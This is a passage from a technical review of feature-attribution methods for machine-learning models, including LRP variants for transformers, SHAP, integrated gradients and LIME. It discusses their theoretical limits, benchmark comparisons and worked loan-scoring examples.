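Bach and colleagues' paper appeared two years before this objection but contains the basis of a reply. They hold that relevance should reflect the signals that units pass to one another during classification. On this view, an explanation can legitimately depend on a network's structure. Network A starts with x₂ and subtracts the excess, while network B passes on x₁, so an account of how each one works should show the difference.

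The reply is good for an engineer who is studying or repairing a particular network. It is a weaker defence of the score (0, 1), because the positive-only rule ignores network A's subtraction, an essential part of its structure. The basic rule follows the whole calculation and gives (1, 0). The reply has little force for a refused loan applicant, whose complaint is about the decision and not the network's structure.

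Some researchers respond with canonization, which means rewriting a network in a standard form before applying LRP. For example, they merge batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations, into the layer before it. This removes some of the dependence on implementation, but researchers who use canonization accept part of the objection, because it makes sense only if some differences in structure should not affect the explanation. Merging batch normalisation would not help with networks A and B, which don't use it.

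Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey lists LRP as implementation invariant in its summary table, with the qualification "standard rules". Their text limits the claim further, to those rules applied to specific architectures. Ancona and colleagues' proof supports the claim for the epsilon rule in ReLU networks, as ε goes to zero and with biases in the denominator. But the gamma rule, which the survey lists among the most common, gives networks A and B different scores, so the table overstates LRP's invariance. The table also lists LRP as passing tests that randomise a model's weights, which is disputed too.

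### What attention and normalisation layers required

The original rules assume that a unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, break this assumption by multiplying activations together and normalising them, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out.

The multiplication happens in attention layers. For each token, the layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It then computes

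$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O=AV .$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns each row of attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so each row of the output $O$ is a weighted average of the values. Both factors in $AV$ depend on the input, and the basic rule does not specify how to divide the relevance between them.

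Normalisation layers divide each token's vector by a measure of its size. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so gradient times input sums to zero across the layer. Suppose a vector is (7, 1), and the layer divides it by its root mean square, which is 5. The first output is 1.4, but gradient times input gives the two inputs scores of 0.028 and −0.028. If the user treats the divisor as a constant 5, the scores are 1.4 and 0, which sum to the output, so the layer conserves relevance.

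*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its version of LRP, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance of $O$ goes to the values and none to the queries and keys that determined those weights.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, changed this by splitting the relevance of a product equally between its factors. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product has a relevance of 2, CP-LRP gives all 2 points to the value, while AttnLRP gives 1 to each. To continue from the attention weights to the raw scores $Z=QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$, AttnLRP approximates the softmax by a linear function near the current input:

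$$R_{Z_i}=Z_i\Bigl(R_{A_i}-A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Bigr).$$

The term in brackets is the relevance of attention weight $i$ minus the relevance it would have if relevance were proportional to the weights. The relevance of each raw score is again split equally between the query and the key.

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and reported higher fidelity than alternative methods. They also reported that it takes about as much computation as a single backward pass and scores units inside the model.

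Developers can implement these rules by changing how software computes gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) changes the gradient calculation locally at the non-linear, attention and normalisation steps, then multiplies the resulting gradient by the input. This takes one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which uses the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients. This should reduce the work of adapting LRP to each new architecture.

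### Results on transformers

AttnLRP's equal split makes its scores depend on the order of multiplication, much as Deep SHAP's do. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they are 12, 6 and 6.

To test whether this matters on real data, You et al. built two small attention networks, without a softmax, to classify handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in different orders. IG's attributions for the two networks were identical, with a correlation of 1, while AttnLRP's had a correlation of 0.79. A standard transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering, so the result does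 not show how large the problem is in practice.

You and colleagues then compared methods on BERT, a 12-layer language model, using single sentences from film reviews (SST) and longer reviews (IMDB). They measured how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out scores, which record the change in output when one token is masked. They also removed tokens in order of relevance, starting with either the least or the most relevant, and compared the effects. A larger gap between the two effects is better.

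| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all the layers and ignores the rest of the network. Both versions of LRP did much better than rollout and IG. It is less clear which version of LRP is better. CP-LRP agreed far better with leave-one-out on the short sentences, but the two versions agreed with it almost equally on the long reviews, and each had the larger removal gap on one dataset.

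You and colleagues attribute much of AttnLRP's error to its treatment of the softmax. When several raw attention scores are large and similar, a linear approximation may miss the effect of removing a token. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the earlier ones, so mixing rules by layer may help in transformers too. These results come from one language model, and leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. It gives each factor in 2 × 3 × 4 a score of 24, for a total of 72, although the product is only 24. It can also miss the importance of a word when another word carries the same information.

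Bakish and colleagues found a different gap in AttnLRP, which, like other earlier versions of LRP, assigns no relevance to information about the order of tokens. Some transformers add this information to the embeddings, while others, including Llama, add it by rotating the queries and keys. In models that add it to the embeddings, the relevance due to position is lost, so the total is not conserved. Their method, PA-LRP, calculates relevance for both the token and its position and combines them into one score.

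The method was tested by varying which tokens the model could see, in order of their scores, and measuring how well the output was preserved. Higher numbers are better.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position scores only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3 8B, next token | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

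PA-LRP did best each time, but by small margins. Position scores alone did almost as well as AttnLRP and beat it on multiple choice. Either positions carry a lot of relevance or this test does not separate the methods well. On DeiT, a vision transformer, PA-LRP was 2.7 to 6.3 points better when the researchers masked the least relevant parts of an image first. When they masked the most relevant parts first, it was worse in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points. PA-LRP also discards negative scores when it combines token and position scores, so its final scores need not sum to the output. Its developers had criticized earlier methods largely for breaking this property, called conservation.

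The best mix of rules may differ from one transformer to another. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares LRP with IG, gradient times input and attention rollout on models of cell data, including ones built on Gemma 2 and Pythia. The paper adopts LRP as its main method and uses the same evaluation to select the most faithful combination of rules for each architecture. This is a sensible way to choose rules for a particular model, but it can overstate LRP's relative performance, because picking the best of several combinations on a test gives LRP an advantage over methods with nothing to tune.

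## The case that attributions do not show how a model will behave

The four methods divide a prediction among the features in different ways. Sceptics question how useful this division is, because it may give no information about the model's output for a different input. A refused applicant needs that information to know what to change, and an engineer needs it to know whether the network would react to a different postcode.

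### One score, two models

Take a model with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare f(x) = x with g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness gives x a score of 1 in each. Near the input, the two models do opposite things:

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.88 |

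Someone who took the score of 1 as a reason to raise x would be right about f but wrong about g, whose output peaks at x = 0.75 and then falls. SHAP compares only the outputs at the two ends. IG uses the points in between, but it averages the slopes, and g's slope falls steadily from +3 to −1, which averages to 1.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and IG. They treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know whether a model has a certain behaviour near an input, such as whether its output rises with income. The user sees the scores and applies some rule, possibly a partly random one, to answer yes or no. Two numbers measure the rule:

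- Sensitivity: the probability that it answers yes when the model has the behaviour, taking the model on which it does worst.
- Specificity: the probability that it answers no when the model lacks the behaviour, again taking the worst model.

A user who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem states that no rule based on the scores can do better than this kind of guessing:

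$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

The argument holds only if some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question and the class of possible models includes models that agree near the input but differ further away. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes "moderately rich" and note that neural networks easily qualify.

The loan model shows how the proof works. Suppose one lender deducts 8 points for every missed payment, as before, and another caps the deduction at 16 points but reaches the cap after a single missed payment. Their deductions are:

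| Missed payments | 0 | 0.5 (the average) | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional model | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Capped model | 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

Both models treat income and debt the same way. SHAP and IG therefore give the refused applicant attributions of −10, −9 and −12 under either model when the average applicant is the baseline. Clearing one of the two missed payments would add 8 points under the proportional model but none under the capped one.

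The general proof constructs pairs of models that get the same scores, although only one has the behaviour in question. It fixes each model's behaviour near the input, then changes the model further away until the scores match. A user's rule based on these scores must answer yes with the same probability $h$ for both models. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $h$ and its specificity at most $1-h$, so the two add up to at most 1.

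The theorem does not directly cover LIME, which lacks completeness, or LRP, whose scores can depend on a network's structure as well as its outputs. The proofs cover only the version of SHAP that fills in absent features without regard to the values of the present ones.

### Why the plain gradient can do better

The gradient at the input distinguishes f from g, since their slopes there are +1 and −1. It also distinguishes the two lenders, with a slope of −8 for missed payments in one model and 0 in the other. A model's behaviour far from the input cannot affect these slopes, which depend only on its behaviour immediately around the input. Bilodeau and colleagues accordingly find that the plain gradient succeeds on sufficiently local questions where SHAP and IG may fail, though the trade-off is that it does not satisfy completeness.

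How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the model. A third lender's curve could have a slope of −8 at two missed payments and be flat below 1.9. The gradient would then correctly predict the effect of clearing a tenth of a payment but badly overestimate the effect of clearing a whole one, which is the least the applicant can clear.

### Tests on trained networks

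A theorem about the worst model in a class might not matter for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks for each and examining 20 test inputs. One task was to decide which way to change a feature to move the output in a chosen direction, which a refused applicant needs to know. The other was to decide whether the network was sensitive to a feature at all, which an engineer might ask about a feature that ought not to matter. Anyone with access to the network can find the correct answers to both by running it on altered inputs.

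SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. On the tabular data, simpler methods based only on the model's behavior near the input sometimes did better. On images, all the methods did poorly.

Twenty inputs per dataset is a small sample, and both tasks concern local behavior, which SHAP and IG with a distant baseline are not designed to measure. But people commonly use the scores for these tasks, and the results are evidence that the problem the theorem describes is not limited to contrived functions.

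### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask a broader question: after seeing an explanation, what does the reader know about the model that the prediction alone did not reveal? The reader starts with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that might be in use, for example all decision trees. The prediction at $x_0$ narrows this class, and the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ may narrow it further:

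$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}.$$

An explanation of a model's prediction at $x_0$ is informative if, with positive probability, it rules out some set of predictions that the model could otherwise have made for other inputs drawn at random. This is a weak requirement. An explanation that determines the model only in a tiny region around $x_0$ meets it, because a random input might fall there.

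Gradients still fail this test when the class contains all differentiable functions, or all polynomials. For any finite set of other inputs, we can change the slope at $x_0$ without changing the function's values at those inputs. Gradients fail even for linear models if the class allows tiny wiggles, because the wiggles can give the slope at one point any value. Günther and colleagues note that many of these negative results carry over to any explanation computable from the gradient. That puts LRP's epsilon rule in doubt too, at least in ReLU networks, where it amounts to gradient times input.

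SHAP scores do not show how a decision tree of unlimited depth will behave. The exact scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If every feature is continuous, a random sample will contain no such input. A deep enough tree can put each sampled applicant in a tiny region of their own and give them any prediction without changing the SHAP scores. The same problem arises for models that add up one function per feature, even though SHAP recovers each function's value exactly, relative to its average. If the function can jump anywhere, knowing that an income of 40 lowers the prediction by ten points does not help predict the effect of an income of 41. The proof assumes continuous features, so it does not apply as it stands to features with small whole-number values, such as the number of missed payments.

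Explanations become informative when the model's complexity is limited, but not when any finite number of further explanations is added. SHAP becomes informative for trees with a known maximum depth, since a tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves and can't give every applicant a separate one. Gradients become informative if both the slope and its rate of change are bounded. Suppose a lender states that the slope for missed payments is −8 at the applicant's record and changes by at most 4 per payment. Clearing one missed payment must then add between 6 and 10 points. Günther and colleagues conclude that whoever supplies an explanation should also supply this kind of guarantee, which seems right, though lenders rarely have one.

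The paper's definition requires certainty. A reader who thinks wildly jagged models are unlikely could still learn something from a SHAP score, and the paper leaves arguments from probability to future work. It covers only tabular data. According to the paper, explanations can still serve as a heuristic for debugging or exploring data, and its objection is to using them where somebody needs to rely on the answer.

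### The formal-logic criticism of SHAP

Other critics judge SHAP by a logical standard, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset. Such a subset guarantees the prediction, but would not if any feature were removed from it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) follows up *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* with a compact example and a count of how often exact Shapley values conflict with this standard.

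Their example has four on/off features. The model outputs 1 only when feature 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on. For an input with everything off, the output is 0. Keeping features 2, 3 and 4 off guarantees that output whatever the value of feature 1, and no other minimal set of features does. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant to this prediction. Yet with all inputs equally likely, its Shapley value is 0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 that each of the other features gets.

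Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off features, each with 16 possible inputs. The right-hand column below is calculated from their counts.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
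| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.2% |

They call Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", but their results support a milder criticism. The share of functions affected is high partly because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs is bad. The most damaging cases are rare, and few trained models resemble a function picked at random from this list.

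The score of 0.17 for feature 1 also has a sensible interpretation. The model outputs 1 for 3 of the 16 possible inputs, and for 3 of the 8 inputs where feature 1 is off. Turning feature 1 off therefore raises the average output, and the positive score correctly reflects this. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the feature with the largest score determined this decision, because changing feature 1 alone would leave the output at 0, while changing any one of the other features would flip it to 1.

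The critics have since moved towards repairing SHAP, so this dispute is now less about whether to use attributions at all than about which value function to use. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps Shapley's rule but replaces the value function, and it reports that the new scores avoid all the known bad cases. One possible value function makes a coalition worth 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, features 2, 3 and 4 then score 1/3 each and feature 1 scores 0. The paper also reports that changing the existing SHAP software to remove some of the problems has a negligible effect on its speed. In July, Marques-Silva (2026) gave a talk titled *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, with the subtitle "From SHAP to nuSHAP".

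### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals and courts should use models people can understand instead of trying to explain black boxes. She says post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which 10% is wrong has no good reason to trust the explanation or the model.

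This argument is aimed at explanations that approximate the model, as a LIME surrogate does within its neighbourhood. It applies less well to SHAP and IG. The −12 for missed payments is exactly right about the gap between this applicant and the average one, and it isn't meant to copy the formula. Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much still applies. She shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A heatmap can show which parts of an image a network uses without showing how it uses them.

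Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. A machine-learned model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is about equally accurate. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one. In a project on failures in New York's power grid, Rudin found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while being able to read the model helped her team find faults in the data and improve the predictions considerably.

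For a lender whose data has a few dozen columns, this is a strong argument, and the lender should at least try a readable model before buying a black box and a tool to explain it. As Rudin acknowledges, the main obstacle is that a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She has much less evidence for images and text. She expects that designers can make vision models somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, but these would still be far from models that a person can understand just by reading them. Many users also have no say in which model they get.

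### What defenders can reply

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that misleading pairs of models exist but not how often they occur in practice. However, the capped loan model is plausible, since lenders might well stop counting after the first missed payment, and Bilodeau and colleagues add an average-case result and experiments. Anyone who wants to use SHAP or IG to answer a question about changes therefore needs evidence that the attributions are not misleading for their own model.

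A better reply is that an attribution describes a difference between the input and the baseline, and that critics fault it for not describing something else. Some baseline is unavoidable. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that requiring scores to add up to the output itself, with no baseline subtracted, leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model returns 5 for every input, no feature makes any difference, yet the scores would have to sum to 5. Sarpong and Commey therefore regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, provided that researchers state the baseline and do not present the scores as the canonical ones.

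On this view, the remedy is to choose a baseline that matches the question. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, f scores +0.10 and g scores −0.08, which are the right signs. The theorem allows this because the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood of interest. For medical models, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends a counterfactual baseline, meaning an input close to the actual one that gets a different outcome. It proves that if the model's gradients are bounded and change slowly, moving the baseline closer to the ideal counterfactual lowers the upper bound on how much IG's scores can differ from the ideal ones. But this guarantee compares one attribution with another, so it can't by itself show that either predicts what the model will do. It also requires the kind of smoothness that Günther and colleagues say the reader has to know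 about.

Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more practical defence. It objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have settled exactly what it measures. It accepts many of the criticisms as guidance for research, but not as a reason to stop using the methods. This answers complaints that nobody has defined "importance", but is less convincing against the theorem, which concerns specific tasks on which the scores may be no better than a guess.

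### Asking the model directly

If the applicant's baseline is the same application with one fewer missed payment, the score for missed payments is the difference between two runs of the model, which is −8 under the proportional lender and 0 under the capped one. The attribution method adds nothing to those two runs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly, and find that this simple approach can outperform more complex attribution methods. The user first states what they want to know precisely enough for a run of the model to bear on it, then runs the model on suitable altered inputs and reads the answer from the outputs.

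The number of model runs a query needs depends on the question. Asking about one feature with the others held fixed takes a handful of runs. Asking about many features that may change together takes far more. Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at about 20,000 for ten features, and it grows exponentially as features are added. For ten features, that is about as many as exact SHAP needs, since evaluating all 1,024 coalitions against 20 background rows would take 20,480 runs. For the pixels of a photograph, it is impractical unless the user asks a narrower question or works with a few large patches. Like LIME and SHAP, queries may also rely on altered inputs that could never occur.

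The applicant, meanwhile, can't run the model at all, and depends on the lender to do it.

Querying a model also requires knowing what to test. Nobody would have thought to test the word "Posting" in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier until LIME listed it. Deleting the word and running the classifier again would then show whether it mattered, regardless of the score LIME had given it.

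## When a fitted surrogate does not match the model

LIME's scores are the weights of a surrogate, so they describe the original model only as far as the surrogate matches it. Suppose the model is f(x) = x² and LIME explains it at x = 0, using samples at −1, 0 and 1 that count equally. The model returns 1, 0 and 1. The best straight line through these points is flat at a height of 2/3, so x gets a score of zero even though it alone determines the output.

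The usual measure of surrogate fit is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate $g$ reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_z \bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \bigl(f(z)-\bar f\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average output over the samples. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant, and a negative value means it does worse. The flat line gets 0. Its slope is still right for very small changes, because x² is level at 0, but it is no guide to what happens when x moves to 1.

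Now take the same model at x = 1, with samples at 0, 1 and 2. The best line is 2x − 1/3:

| x | Model | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 (the input) | 1 | 1.67 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.67 | −0.33 |

R² is now 0.92, but the three errors are the same as they were around x = 0. The model's output varies more here, so the same errors make up a smaller share of the variation. The largest error is at the input whose prediction the user asked about.

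### Where the mismatch comes from

Like curvature, interactions between features make the surrogate differ from the model, as with the lender who adds points only for applicants with both a steady job and a guarantor.

Sometimes the explanation's features cannot express what the model does. The sepia photographs in the LIME paper are an example, and more samples would not help. The bins in tabular LIME cause a milder version of this problem. As Garreau and von Luxburg point out, one surrogate cannot match the model for everyone in the same bins. If two applicants in the same bins differ only in earning 20 and 44, the loan formula scores them 12 points apart. Their shared surrogate gives both the same score, so it must be wrong by at least 6 points for one of them. Narrower bins reduce the error, and users can also turn binning off.

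The samples may also lie far from the input. Tabular LIME picks each column's bin at random, so with ten columns of four bins each, the average sample matches the input in only 2.5 columns. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *ABLE* that sampling close to the input can also cause problems. If the input is far from the decision boundary, where the model's classification changes, all the nearby samples may fall on one side of it. Many different surrogates then classify every sample correctly, but most of their boundaries run in the wrong direction.

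Too few samples make the weights vary between runs. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that text LIME's weights converge as the number of samples grows, but the number their proof requires scales with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, multiplied by $e^{10/\nu^2}$ for a kernel width of $\nu$. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone exceeds 10⁶⁹. In practice, the weights are far more stable than this guarantee suggests. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compared repeated LIME runs on eight tabular datasets, using a similarity score on which 1 means that the weights have identical proportions. Linear surrogates scored between 0.980 and 0.999, but their R² ranged from 0.243 to 0.886. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices, the similarity was 0.999 and the R² only 0.297, so getting similar weights on repeated runs is not evidence that the surrogate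 fits the model.

Finally, a penalty on large weights pulls them towards zero. The default penalty of 1 rarely matters with thousands of samples, but a penalty of 1,000 shrank the weights noticeably in Garreau and von Luxburg's tests. Even the default can matter when the kernel width is so narrow that most samples have almost no influence on the fit.

### How the kernel width can hide a feature

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME's weights approach for a linear model as the number of samples grows. They studied a slightly simplified LIME that draws samples from a normal distribution and weights them by their actual distance from the input. If the model multiplies feature $j$ by $a_j$, their formula for the feature's LIME weight amounts to

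$$\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr),$$

where $m_j^{\text{in}}$ and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ are the weighted averages of the feature among samples inside and outside the input's bin.

LIME's weights are proportional to the model's partial derivatives, but the factor multiplying each derivative depends on the sampling and not on the model. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and a kernel width of 1, LIME gives the two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's weight falls to zero but the first feature's does not.

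For example, suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the input is 0.5, in a bin that runs from 0 to 0.67. The weighted samples centre on 0.5/(1 + ν²), where ν is the kernel width, so a wider kernel moves the centre from the input towards the mean. At a width of 0.69, the centre is 0.34, the middle of the bin. The samples inside and outside the bin then have the same average, so the feature gets a weight of zero however steep its slope is.

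More samples do not remove the error at the input either. For a linear model, as samples are added, the surrogate's prediction approaches the model's output for the average sample in the input's bins, which generally differs from its output for the input itself. Suppose again that the sampled incomes in the refused applicant's bin average 36. The applicant earns 40, so income alone makes the surrogate's prediction 2 points too low.

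In their later analysis of the default software, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the kernel width doesn't affect the weights for a linear model, but the number of bins can shrink them to nearly zero. They spread training data evenly between −10 and 10 and explained an input near the middle. The weights were sizeable with four bins per feature but all close to zero with five, because the input then fell in the central bin, whose average equals the average of the other four.

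With non-linear models, the kernel width does affect the default software. As the width approaches zero, only samples in exactly the same bins as the input count towards the fit. That leaves nothing to compare them with, so every feature's weight goes to zero. At intermediate widths, a feature's weight can change sign. In Mardaoui and Garreau's example, the word "came" counted against a prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2.

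Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found similar effects for a random forest trained on wine data, with binning turned off. At a width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a score of zero. It gave non-zero scores at widths of 0.75 and 100, but the two rankings of the features differed. They also plotted the surrogate's fit at many widths for two inputs, and it never explained more than 60% of the variation in the forest's output.

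Garreau and von Luxburg advise using a large width and consider the default adequate. A large width keeps the weights from vanishing, but at very large widths every sample counts about equally, so the explanation is no longer local. Because a straight line is a reasonable surrogate for a complex model only in a small region, the scores can become stable while describing the model less accurately.

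### A good average can hide a poor fit at the input

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measures how surrogate fit changes with distance from the input. The model was a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 inputs that the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and for each one fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability, to 3,000 samples and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The skill column, like R², compares the surrogate's squared error with that of a constant prediction.

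| Distance from the input | Share of test samples | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall skill of 0.74 can mislead because it mostly reflects samples far from the input. At the inputs themselves, the surrogates' probabilities were off by 0.19 on average. Burger chose hard cases, with inputs on a curved boundary that a straight one cannot follow, and the surrogates did not use LIME's distance weights. The experiment shows that an average can hide errors at the input, but not how often this happens with LIME.

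Burger then tested LIME's own fitting procedure on Adult, a standard dataset of census records. The model was a random forest that used six columns, including age, weekly working hours and occupation. Burger explained 250 predictions, 25 from each of ten random splits of the data, and fitted surrogates to six samples for each prediction. The reference method drew complete records from the 150 most similar people in the training data. The second sample repeated this method with a fresh draw, three more shuffled some or all of the columns to break up the combinations of values, and the sixth used LIME's own sampling. Burger tested every surrogate on the 50 most similar people in data that the forest had not seen.

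| Sampling | Mean squared error | Error at the input | Top feature differs from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records (reference) | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – |
| Complete records, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90.0% |

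In the first five rows, the average error hardly changed, but the most important feature changed for up to a fifth of the people. Just redrawing the samples changed it for 8%. Shuffling also reduced the error at the input by about a fifth, which the average error does not reflect.

LIME's default sampling produced nearly three times the reference method's average error, and it did worse in all ten splits. The test favours the other methods to some extent, because LIME samples from the whole training population while the test uses only similar people. Burger also cautions that LIME's sampling differs from the rest in several ways at once, so the result does not identify the cause. Still, a user who wants to know how the model treats people like the one being explained would get a poor answer from LIME's default sampling. About 18% of its surrogates' outputs for the test records fell below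 0 or above 1, so they were not valid probabilities.

Some samples may be impossible in the real world. In a separate test on five numerical columns of the Adult data, Burger added normally distributed noise to people's records, and 73% of the samples broke physical limits. Most had a negative capital gain or capital loss, neither of which can go below zero. If someone has zero in both, the noise makes at least one negative 75% of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better. In the six-column test, which left out capital gains and losses, LIME's own sampling broke such limits only 0.2% of the time, but a separate detector flagged 36% of its samples as unusual, compared with 10% of real records.

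### Better samples and more flexible surrogates

Gaudel and colleagues argue that the scores vanish because LIME ignores the kernel width when it generates samples and uses it only to weight them afterwards. With a narrow kernel, almost all the weight falls on the input itself. Their method, s-LIME, draws samples at roughly the distance set by the width and weights them equally. (The "s" stands for "smoothed"; a separate method called S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable result needs.) For images, s-LIME fades patches partway to black instead of removing them. If the model is smooth, the scores approach its gradient as the width shrinks, instead of vanishing.

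The table gives average R² for some of their tests, with each method at the width that suited it best:

| Model | Data | LIME | s-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network (ResNet) | Brightness of stars over time | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Small neural network | Compas (reoffending) | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Small neural network | Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Random forest | Compas (reoffending) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Decision tree | Diabetes | 0.46 | 0.46 |

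Part of the improvement comes from making the task easier, since any smooth model is nearly linear over a short enough distance. But s-LIME was also better at finding the features a model used. For a logistic regression on the Compas data, it found all of them, while LIME found 52% on average. s-LIME brought little benefit for trees and forests, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. It also cannot handle text, because a word is either present or absent.

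No single width suits every input. For three inputs to the deep network, s-LIME fitted best at widths of about 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. Gaudel and colleagues found that explanations using the width with the highest R² also tended to identify the most truly important features, which supports using R² to choose the width.

ABLE, proposed by Khadka and colleagues, samples at the decision boundary. It alters a point near the input until the model's classification flips, then alters the new point until it flips back. The resulting pair lies just on either side of the boundary, and a linear surrogate fitted to many such pairs follows the boundary closely. Across 18 combinations of dataset and neural network, LIME's R² averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, while the four versions of ABLE averaged between 0.83 and 0.91. However, Khadka and colleagues scored each method on its own kind of sample,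 so these figures are not directly comparable. For an applicant far below the cut-off, ABLE explains the nearest part of the boundary rather than how the score behaves around the applicant.

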